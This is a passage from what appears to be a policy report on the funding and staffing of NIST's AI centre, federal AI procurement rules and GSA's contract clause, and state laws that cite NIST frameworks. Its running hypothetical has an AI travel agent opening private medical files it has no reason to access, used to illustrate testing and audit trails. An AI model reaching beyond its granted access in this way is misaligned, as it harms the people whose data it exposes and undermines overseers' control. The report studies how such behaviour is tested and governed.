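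But the gap may be widening. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British trade association techUK, lists the same sum in the final budget. Neither source gives the number of years the money covers, so adding all of it to the annual figure would be wrong.

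### Staff losses since 2025

In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs imminently and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 500 of NIST's about 3,400 employees were at risk and considered the institute "effectively done for". The institute survived under a new name, but NIST as a whole lost more people than those reports predicted.

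NIST's workforce shrank by 17 per cent in the year after January 2025, according to government personnel data analysed in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). More than 700 people left. Only about 80 of them took the government's main resignation offer, which kept paying employees for several months if they agreed to go, and the data show no completed formal layoffs at NIST. The science agencies hired very few replacements, and new employees made up no more than 2 per cent of each agency's workforce.

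The Information Technology Laboratory, which helps run the AI Agent Standards Initiative, lost a larger share of its staff than NIST as a whole. Its director, Kevin Stine, told a government advisory board that about 89 people had left in a year and 289 remained, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is a loss of nearly a quarter. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and soon lost more than 20 per cent of them, including its chief.

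NIST has tried to protect AI from the cuts. Between 2025 and 2026, positions in its laboratory programmes fell from 2,675 to 2,450, while AI positions rose from 81 to 93. These figures count the positions NIST is allowed to fill. In 2025 the 81 AI positions amounted to the equivalent of 67 people working full-time for the year.

The centre has found it hard to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. The centre also struggles to compete on pay. Most of the technical posts in the 2027 request would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more at private companies. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Short tours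 might work for a model evaluation that takes a few weeks, but a standards committee can take years to finish a document, so an expert might leave before the vote.

### The National Academies' study of NIST's buildings

The condition of NIST's buildings is a much older problem. Congress asked for an independent assessment, and in September 2021 NIST contracted with the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, to carry it out. A committee of about a dozen experts held 12 meetings over 18 months, according to MeriTalk. Its members visited laboratories, spoke to staff, reviewed NIST's repair plans and cost estimates, and interviewed officials at other research organisations.

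The resulting report, the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), found that 63 per cent of research buildings and 69 per cent of other buildings failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Staff estimated that poor facilities reduced their efficiency by 10 to 40 per cent, typically 20 per cent. These estimates come from people who would benefit from new laboratories, but specific failures support them. One quantum physics project waited 18 months for a suitable room, and a flood destroyed a balance that had helped scientists redefine the kilogram.

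Kent Rochford, a committee member, gave the backlog of deferred maintenance as $834 million in Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. The committee conditionally endorsed NIST's own recovery plan, which called for two kinds of spending for at least 12 years:

- $300 million to $400 million a year for construction and major renovation
- $120 million to $150 million a year for maintenance and repairs.

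The Biden administration's 2024 budget request included significant investment in NIST's buildings and referred to the study, according to NIST. But Congress provided nothing for construction and major renovation in 2024, 2025 or 2026, and NIST last received such money in 2018. Maintenance funding stayed at $87.8 million in 2024 and 2025, then rose to $128 million in 2026, which is within the recommended range before adjusting for inflation since 2022. The Trump administration and the House committee proposed returning to $87.8 million in 2027. Congress also put $258 million for outside projects into NIST's 2026 construction account, making the account three times as large as the amount NIST can spend on its own buildings.

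*NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek 2026) reports that in March 2026 NIST put its "mission-critical" maintenance backlog at $678 million. That figure covers only a first group of priority projects, so it does not necessarily mean that the backlog has shrunk since 2023. After paying for routine maintenance, NIST had $75 million left for the backlog in 2026. Even if nothing else broke, it would need nine years to clear these projects at that rate, or 20 years at the 2025 rate.

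Poor buildings probably harm AI work less than quantum physics, since testing a language model doesn't require precise humidity control. Power cuts can still interrupt testing, however, and the committee reported them about once a month at NIST's Colorado campus. NIST also charges its research programmes for the cost of running its buildings, so money for AI research probably helps cover it.

### What the shortages mean for standards work

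NIST can do less on standards committees when experienced staff leave. An engineer who has spent five years on an AI committee knows which objections other countries will raise and which compromises they have already rejected. A replacement can read the drafts but needs time to learn these things. Stine said that the cuts had forced his laboratory to concentrate on critical technologies and the administration's priorities. Under that policy, NIST is likely to keep its seats on AI committees and lose some on lower-priority subjects.

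Staff shortages also slow testing. NIST and a Canadian agency check whether encryption products meet government standards before federal agencies rely on them. In early 2026 NIST found that its 30 most recent checks had taken 348 days on average. It had cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the programme's manager, David Hawes, said this was "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter had they stayed. Encryption testers have an agreed standard to check against, whereas NIST must first develop the test for AI agents, which takes more research and judgement.

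AI tests can also require a lot of computing. Suppose an AI travel agent makes 1,000 test bookings without opening a private file. It could still plausibly open one in as many as three of every 1,000 bookings. To be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, NIST would need roughly 3,000 bookings without a violation, and it would have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer changed the model. If NIST can't pay for this, it must run a smaller test or accept free access and computing from the company whose product it is judging.

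Britain's experience suggests that a bigger budget would not remove this dependence on AI companies. Its new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. However, a well-funded laboratory can design its own tests and check a company's results, even if it still needs the company's model.

### Whether more money would make a difference

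There is a good argument that NIST does not need much money to write a general framework, because convening is cheap and companies lend their own experts, as they did for the AI RMF. The argument is weaker when participants disagree about a technical fact that only one of them can test. If a developer claims that a proposed test for AI agents is unreliable, NIST needs people and computing to check the claim. Otherwise it has to take the developer's word or leave the test out.

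Critics are also right that money would not give NIST any authority. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government forced them offline in June 2026, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month. More staff could have helped the centre produce more assessments, but would not have allowed it to publish them.

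The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer considers it more influential within government. One possible reason is that it has more money, so it can run more tests and find more problems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models list vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the American centre, although the centre may have reported some privately. Another possible reason is political support. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in July a minister announced that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports.

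More money would therefore be most useful for producing evidence, which could make it harder for a company to win an argument in a standards committee simply by knowing more than everyone else. Congress could not turn NIST into a regulator by increasing its budget.

It is unclear how much money would be enough. Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill on the centre, told Kratsios in July that the centre needed close to $100 million a year, slightly more than the estimates of the British institute's budget. A month earlier, Roll Call had quoted him as saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needed. The $20 million in his bill was the most that House rules allowed, according to Transformer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a separate research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department, because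 no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. Such a laboratory could do the expensive research and testing, but NIST would still need its own experts to use the results in standards committees.

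## How federal purchasing makes NIST guidance binding

NIST cannot order a company to follow its guidance, but a federal agency can make following it a condition of a contract. In computer security, Congress and the White House have used this method to require most companies that run systems for the government to follow one of NIST's publications. They have hardly used it for AI. The White House's two 2025 memoranda on buying AI do not mention NIST, and the main federal contract clause on AI, which took effect in October 2026, relies on NIST mostly for definitions.

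### From a voluntary text to a contract

NIST guidance is voluntary when published. It becomes binding on a supplier when Congress or OMB tells agencies to apply it and an agency writes it into the supplier's contract. NIST controls only the text. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so a supplier doesn't have to follow the guidance until it signs, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe such memoranda as a bridge between the principles in executive orders and the daily practice of agencies.

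How strictly a NIST text binds agencies depends largely on the verb OMB uses. If OMB writes that agencies "must" use the text, a contracting officer has to include it unless an exception applies. If OMB writes "should," an agency can decline with a reason. If the agency only has to "consider" the text, it can read it and set it aside.

### Security controls that agencies must use

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of roughly a thousand security and privacy controls, which are safeguards that one organisation can put in place and another can check. One control, least privilege, limits each user or program to the access it needs for its task. Under that control, an AI travel agent could reach an airline's booking system but not employees' medical files.

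NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is a guideline, but other rules make it compulsory for federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including information that contractors hold. FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, requires agencies to select their controls from SP 800-53, and OMB's Circular A-130 requires them to apply NIST's security guidelines more generally. National security systems follow separate rules.

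An agency first judges whether a breach of a system would cause low, moderate or high harm. NIST supplies a starting set of controls for each level, which the agency adjusts to suit the system. An assessor then checks whether the controls work, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, confirms that this process applies to AI. An AI system that an agency or its contractor operates as an information system "must receive an authorization to operate" before anyone deploys it.

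Cloud suppliers usually go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies rely on one security review of a service. Its requirements have traditionally come from NIST SP 800-53. A company that hosts AI models for several agencies therefore has a strong commercial reason to build its service around NIST's controls, even though it could lawfully ignore them in its non-federal work.

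NIST can also change what agencies and suppliers must do by revising the catalogue. Circular A-130 generally gives agencies a year to make existing systems comply with a new version, so OMB does not have to write a new memorandum each time. This gives NIST considerable influence over companies it has no power to regulate.

The AI RMF would be harder to enforce in the same way because it often contains no fixed requirement for an assessor to check. Under SP 800-53, an assessor can check whether a travel agent's account has access to medical files. But NIST designed SP 800-53 to protect information and computers, and it does not measure how readily a model would help someone make a biological weapon. NIST has begun to adapt it for AI, and in August 2025 proposed "overlays", which are selections of controls for particular kinds of AI system, including agents. Agencies already have the procedures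 to apply them.

### The AI memoranda from 2024 to 2025

In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI under the Biden administration. For AI that could affect people's rights or safety, it required agencies to follow minimum practices that OMB had written itself, such as testing a system before using it. It only "encouraged" agencies to adopt further practices from NIST's AI RMF. NIST still influenced the mandatory practices, because the executive order behind the memorandum had directed OMB to draw on the framework. A companion memorandum that autumn, M-24-18, covered buying AI.

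*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced M-24-10. It merged the earlier categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, housing, job or safety. Agencies must apply minimum practices to such systems and assess their impact. These requirements again come from OMB's own list, so a supplier that follows the AI RMF could still fail to meet them.

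M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 and gives agencies detailed instructions on contracts without naming NIST. Agencies must test bidders' products "to the greatest extent practicable". After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor the system regularly. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which the supplier should not be able to see. An agency may let the supplier do the testing, but it must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable.

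These rights are useful to a buyer, and they resemble NIST's own approach of testing models on sequestered data. But OMB did not tell agencies whose test to use, and its memorandum does not cover the development of general tests and standards, which is much of NIST's AI work. An agency can choose a NIST method, and the usual preference for consensus standards applies if a suitable one exists.

The strongest wording concerns political neutrality. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". It covers large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text in response to prompts. Every new request for bids on an LLM must include contract terms on two principles: the model should be truthful when a user asks for facts, and it should not favour "ideological dogmas". Agencies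 should tell suppliers that relevant requirements are material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

M-26-04 goes somewhat further than M-25-22 by requiring agencies to ask every LLM supplier for a minimum set of documents, including an acceptable use policy and a card that summarises the model, its data or the whole system. The card often lists known risks and test scores. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of the supplier's own bias tests. But OMB did not name a NIST method for measuring truthfulness or neutrality, so two agencies could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

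Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The criticism of self-evaluation is fair if M-26-04 is read alone, but M-25-22 also directs agencies to test what they buy, so an agency that followed both memos would have its own results as well as the supplier's. The criticism about existing contracts is hard to dispute, since agencies only "should" amend them, and only "to the extent practicable".

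The Pentagon has begun to put M-26-04 into contracts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relays reporting by DefenseScoop, the department sent its buyers standard wording on 20 October 2026 and told them compliance was mandatory. Nothing comparable requires agencies to use the AI RMF, although the House bill of May 2026 would.

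### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, so one clause in its contracts can affect many agencies. Its first draft on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have required suppliers to provide, on request, system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". That would have written the framework directly into contracts, although the requirement was so loose that a supplier could probably have met it with an existing document.

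Industry objected to much of the draft, and GSA published a milder version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says this version protected trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

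Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause uses the AI RMF to determine which companies it covers. An appendix to the framework sorts AI work into design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A supplier must pass the clause's duties on to any subcontractor that does one of these tasks and handles government data. This reference to the framework does not require companies to follow its advice on managing risk. GSA used SP 800-53 in a similar way, to help define open-source components, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

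GSA weakened some of the other terms between March and September and strengthened one:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Documentation consistent with the framework | Task categories that identify which subcontractors are covered |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must maximise use of American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
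| Neutrality | No partisan or ideological judgements built into outputs | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs if it broke the neutrality principles | Supplier pays no more than 25 per cent of the affected order |

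The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. It is in effect a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after public comment (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A future GSA administrator could drop the references to NIST without asking Congress, or replace them with a requirement to pass a NIST test.

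### GSA's testing partnership with NIST

NIST may gain more influence through the tests agencies run. In March 2026 its AI centre, then called CAISI, signed an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a GSA platform on which federal employees can try models from different developers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help GSA and other agencies evaluate performance, security and functionality in the tasks federal employees do, and measure how well a system works after deployment.

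GSA expects the centre to provide tools, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and checklists that other agencies can use. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA hoped to add 16 by the end of the year. If most of these agencies used the same NIST checklist before buying, suppliers would have to prepare for it even if no memorandum mentioned NIST.

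The final clause would help bring such tests into use. In it, GSA reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will reports. GSA could use a NIST method for these assessments. But the partnership agreement only offers agencies help, and the clause sets no pass mark, so an agency could still buy a model that did badly on an excellent NIST test.

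### One sale, from memorandum to evidence

Suppose a small company sells an AI travel agent to a civilian agency through GSA. The company wrote the booking software, but it rents the underlying LLM from a frontier developer, which runs the model on its own servers. The main duties come from four sources:

| Source of the duty | What the supplier must do | Evidence | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|---|
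| M-26-04 | Describe the LLM | Acceptable use policy, model card, user guides and a contact for feedback | None |
| M-25-22 | Let the agency test the product | Results on the agency's own data | A NIST method is optional |
| Security law and Circular A-130 | Protect the system | A security assessment and an official's signed authorisation | SP 800-53 supplies the controls |
| GSA clause | Vet subcontractors and pass on duties to them | Contract terms, signed statements, and audit or certification papers | The AI RMF defines the tasks covered |

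The agency first decides whether the AI travel agent is high-impact. Booking flights probably isn't high-impact, so the minimum practices in M-25-21 would not apply. They would apply if the agency used the same LLM's output as the main basis for deciding who gets housing aid. The agency's duties depend on how it uses the model, even if the model's dangerous abilities are the same in both cases.

The supplier then has to collect documents that only the developer can provide. OMB acknowledges this and tells agencies to consider how far removed a supplier is from the developer. It also advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where possible, including model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A small supplier may therefore hand over the developer's public model card and have little to add about how the model was trained.

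Before choosing a vendor, the agency tests the product. It might create 1,000 trips, plant medical files that the travel agent has no reason to open, and count how often the travel agent opens one. NIST's guidance on benchmarks could help the agency design the test and interpret the count. Separately, a security assessor checks whether the controls from SP 800-53 block the travel agent's account from accessing the files. If they don't, the official responsible can refuse to authorise the system, which would prevent the agency from deploying it.

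The GSA clause applies because the LLM is a material feature of the product and government data goes directly into it. The developer receives employees' travel details on its servers, so the supplier must pass the relevant duties on to the developer. If the supplier instead downloaded a model and ran it without the developer's help, the developer would never handle government data, and the supplier would not have to pass on those duties. Nvidia argued for this approach in its comments on the draft, writing that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who created the model. The approach makes sense for protecting data, but it leaves out developers that never handle the data, even though they know the most about how their models behave.

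The clause also helps the agency check the steps behind a booking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works in several steps must make a summary of its recorded steps available, including through an audit trail. The summary could show that the travel agent had opened a medical file while making a correct booking. It need not explain the model's internal reasoning, so the agency might not learn why the agent opened the file.

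According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the supplier must give 30 days' written notice before it replaces the LLM. If an incident affects government data in the LLM, the supplier must also report it within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it resolves the problem, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. The supplier may first need to hear about the incident from the developer, so its contract with the developer matters.

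If the travel agent keeps opening private files, the agency can suspend it at once and might also end the contract for cause. On a $400,000 order, the supplier would then owe at most $100,000 towards the cost of removing the system. That could be a serious loss for a small supplier but would be negligible for a frontier developer.

### How much of the industry purchasing can reach

Leading developers do not routinely publish the federal share of their revenue, but the known contracts look small beside their total sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would be 1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a version of their chat services for $1. They evidently wanted federal customers for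 reasons besides immediate income, such as future sales or the prestige of government approval.

Revenue therefore understates the government's leverage, although the government may not use that leverage to make AI safer. GSA's March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing an agency's request on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", which might have included a developer's rule against helping with certain weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The Vanguard USA reported that by October Anthropic was asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government can use purchasing to impose whatever terms it currently prefers, and those may differ from NIST's advice.

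Under M-25-21, agencies can also waive some duties for high-impact systems. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they must track each waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly. Public disclosure lets outsiders see how often agencies make exceptions. Phrases such as "to the greatest extent practicable" may weaken the duties more, because an agency that decides a test is impracticable does not need a waiver.

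M-25-22 exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, but it covers a word processor that people buy mainly for its AI. Mondaq reports that GSA's clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, even though federal purchasing law favours ordinary commercial terms for commercial products. Suppliers had hoped that this preference would protect their standard contracts.

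The larger gaps are in defence and intelligence purchasing. M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. M-26-04 also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. These exemptions probably cover some of the government's most dangerous uses of frontier models, which fall under separate rules.

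Purchasing also takes effect late. An agency normally acquires rights over a model when it buys access to it, and by then the developer has usually trained the model, tested it and released it to other customers. NIST's centre can act before any agency has bought a model, under its voluntary agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none.

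Agencies could use contracts to influence earlier stages indirectly. OMB already encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version. An agency could go further and buy only from developers that had used a NIST method to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. Developers that wanted the contract would have a reason to change how they prepare models for all their customers. But such a contract would not affect models that a developer keeps for its own use, or developers that do not sell to the government.

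## State laws that use NIST frameworks as a legal benchmark

A state legislature can give a NIST framework legal force by rewarding companies that follow it or penalising those that don't. States have done this only weakly for AI. Texas offers companies a narrow defence that sometimes depends on a NIST text, and Montana requires some operators of critical infrastructure to consider one. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers directly, but on standards they mainly require developers to describe which ones they use and how. Colorado's law would have given companies the clearest reward for following the AI RMF, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

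### Four legal uses of a framework

Suppose a company sells an AI travel agent, and a state wants the company to manage its risks as NIST advises. The legislature could use the AI RMF in four ways:

- It could impose a duty to follow the framework. The company would break the law by ignoring it, even if the travel agent never harmed anyone.
- It could create an affirmative defence. The company could lawfully ignore the framework, but if it broke some other rule, it would escape liability by proving that it had followed the framework.
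- It could create a presumption of reasonable care. In a case about carelessness, the court would assume that a company following the framework had been careful, and the other side could still win by proving otherwise.
- It could impose a duty to disclose. The company would have to publish whether or how it used the framework, and would break the law by keeping silent or lying.

The defence is modelled on Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a cybersecurity law. After a data breach, customers sometimes sue the business that held their data and argue that its security was inadequate. In Ohio, the business has an affirmative defence if it kept to a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The legislature listed several, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The Act doesn't require businesses to follow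 any of these frameworks, but a business that follows none of them can't use the defence.

The newer AI laws fit the four categories imperfectly:

| Law | Legal use | Operative words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Presumption of reasonable care, and a defence | "reasonable care" | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No duty of care for a presumption to support | "materially influence" | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
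| Texas HB 149 | Affirmative defence, with conditions | "substantially complies with the most recent version" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Duty to consider | "considers guidance and standards in the latest version" | In force since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Duty to disclose | "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
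| New York RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to disclose, with a yearly audit | "has substantially complied" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Evidence in a lawsuit | "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
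| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors | "covered AI audit" | Signed; registry due by 1 January 2029 |

None of these laws simply orders a company to follow the AI RMF.

### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A company could show this care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). If the attorney general sued, the court would have presumed that a company meeting the act's requirements had taken reasonable care. The act also gave an affirmative defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with the framework.

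The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a bill delaying it, as Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* reported, which moved the date to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, with the Justice Department's support. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026), a law firm's blog post, the court stayed enforcement in April. A stay pauses a law without deciding whether it is valid. Colorado's attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes.

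Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny of the original act's breadth by the federal government and Polis. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps transparency and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

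Colorado's retreat is poor evidence about whether the AI RMF works as a benchmark, because the objections concerned how much the act regulated, and no company ever had to prove to a court that its programme matched the framework.

### A Texas defendant who pleads the AI RMF

Texas has the only NIST-based defence now in force. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* mainly prohibits developing or using AI for harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, which leaves enforcement almost entirely to the attorney general. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure, and much less for one that it could have cured.

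Suppose an engineer secretly instructs the AI travel agent to refuse hotel rooms to customers of one ethnic group, in breach of civil rights law, and a customer complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can demand information from the developer, including the metrics it uses to evaluate the system and any limitations it knows about. Before suing, the attorney general must give the developer 60 days' written notice. If the developer fixes the fault, documents the fix and changes its internal policies within that time, the attorney general cannot sue. The defence matters only if the developer does not do this in time, or if the violation cannot be cured.

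Under the act, a developer that is sued can escape liability if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Complying with the AI RMF is not a defence on its own. Only the internal review option requires a framework, and the developer must substantially comply with either the latest version of the AI RMF's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The act does not name the AI RMF itself, but the AI RMF would almost certainly qualify as another recognised framework.

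The act does not specify who must prove all this. A court would probably put the burden on the developer, since the developer is the one claiming an exception:

| What the developer must show | Useful evidence | What the state could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Its internal review discovered the violation | A dated review plan, system logs, the reviewer's report | Whether the developer learned of it from the attorney general first |
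| Its framework is a recognised one | The published text, and proof that other organisations use it | Very little, for the AI RMF |
| It substantially complies | Records of who assessed each risk, what they tested and what managers decided | How many gaps are too many, and whether the tests were any good |

Compliance would probably take up most of the trial. NIST's profile suggests about 200 actions, and the developer could present its records for the relevant ones. On bias, for example, it might produce a pre-release test in which 1,000 pairs of customers, identical except for apparent ethnicity, asked for a room. If the travel agent treated the two customers differently in 30 pairs, and managers recorded the result but changed nothing, the developer would have measured the risk, as NIST advises, but managed it badly. Each side could find an expert to support its position on whether this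 was substantial compliance.

A well-advised developer might avoid the argument altogether. If it finds the hidden instruction by attacking its own system in a test, or because a customer complains, it can use the defence without following any framework. Read literally, the law might even count the attorney general's notice as feedback from someone "who believes a violation has occurred", but that would excuse almost everyone, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading. Testing and ordinary complaints clearly qualify, though, which leaves Texas companies little legal reason to adopt NIST's profile.

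The act also contains a rebuttable presumption "that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter". It applies to everyone, whether or not they follow a framework. Its effect is unclear, because the chapter's prohibitions mostly depend on intent and none sets out a duty of reasonable care.

The defence matters even less for frontier risks. Under this act, a defendant is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, so a developer whose model helps someone else plan an attack would ordinarily not need a NIST document to defend itself. No court is known to have interpreted these provisions.

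### Montana's duty to consider

Montana's law comes closer to requiring deployers to follow a framework, but it only requires them to consider one. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) took effect immediately. Anyone who deploys AI that controls a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part, must write a risk management policy. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the policy must be "reasonable" and must consider the latest version of the AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. The code gives the standard's number as 4200, evidently a misprint for 42001.

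A power company could meet the requirement to consider the AI RMF by reading it and recording its reasons for rejecting most of it. The word "reasonable" gives a court more basis for judging compliance, though the legislature did not define it. The company can also write the policy after deploying the system, and a plan it prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An inspector could have checked this by switching the AI off and timing how long staff took to regain control. Legislators removed that requirement and kept the requirement for a policy, which is much harder to test.

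### What frontier developers must disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The laws apply most fully to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks.

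California requires the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. The New York State Senate's text is slightly more demanding, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses "approaches," as California does. None of the three clauses names NIST. A NIST guideline might count as a national standard or a best practice, but a developer could argue that the AI RMF is neither.

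A developer could therefore meet this part of the law by writing that it has read the AI RMF and prefers its own methods. But developers must also follow the plans they publish. If a developer's plan promises to run a NIST test before every release, skipping the test breaks state law, even though the promise was voluntary. In Illinois the penalty can reach $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer can drop the promise by changing its plan, but it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

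This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague, but it also gives journalists and competitors something to check, since a developer that ignores a widely used NIST method must either omit it from its plan or explain how it approaches such methods. It is unclear which effect will be stronger, because only California's law has been in force long enough for developers to have published anything under it.

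New York's requirements may become more specific. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department has regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers for almost a decade, so it has experience turning general duties into detailed ones.

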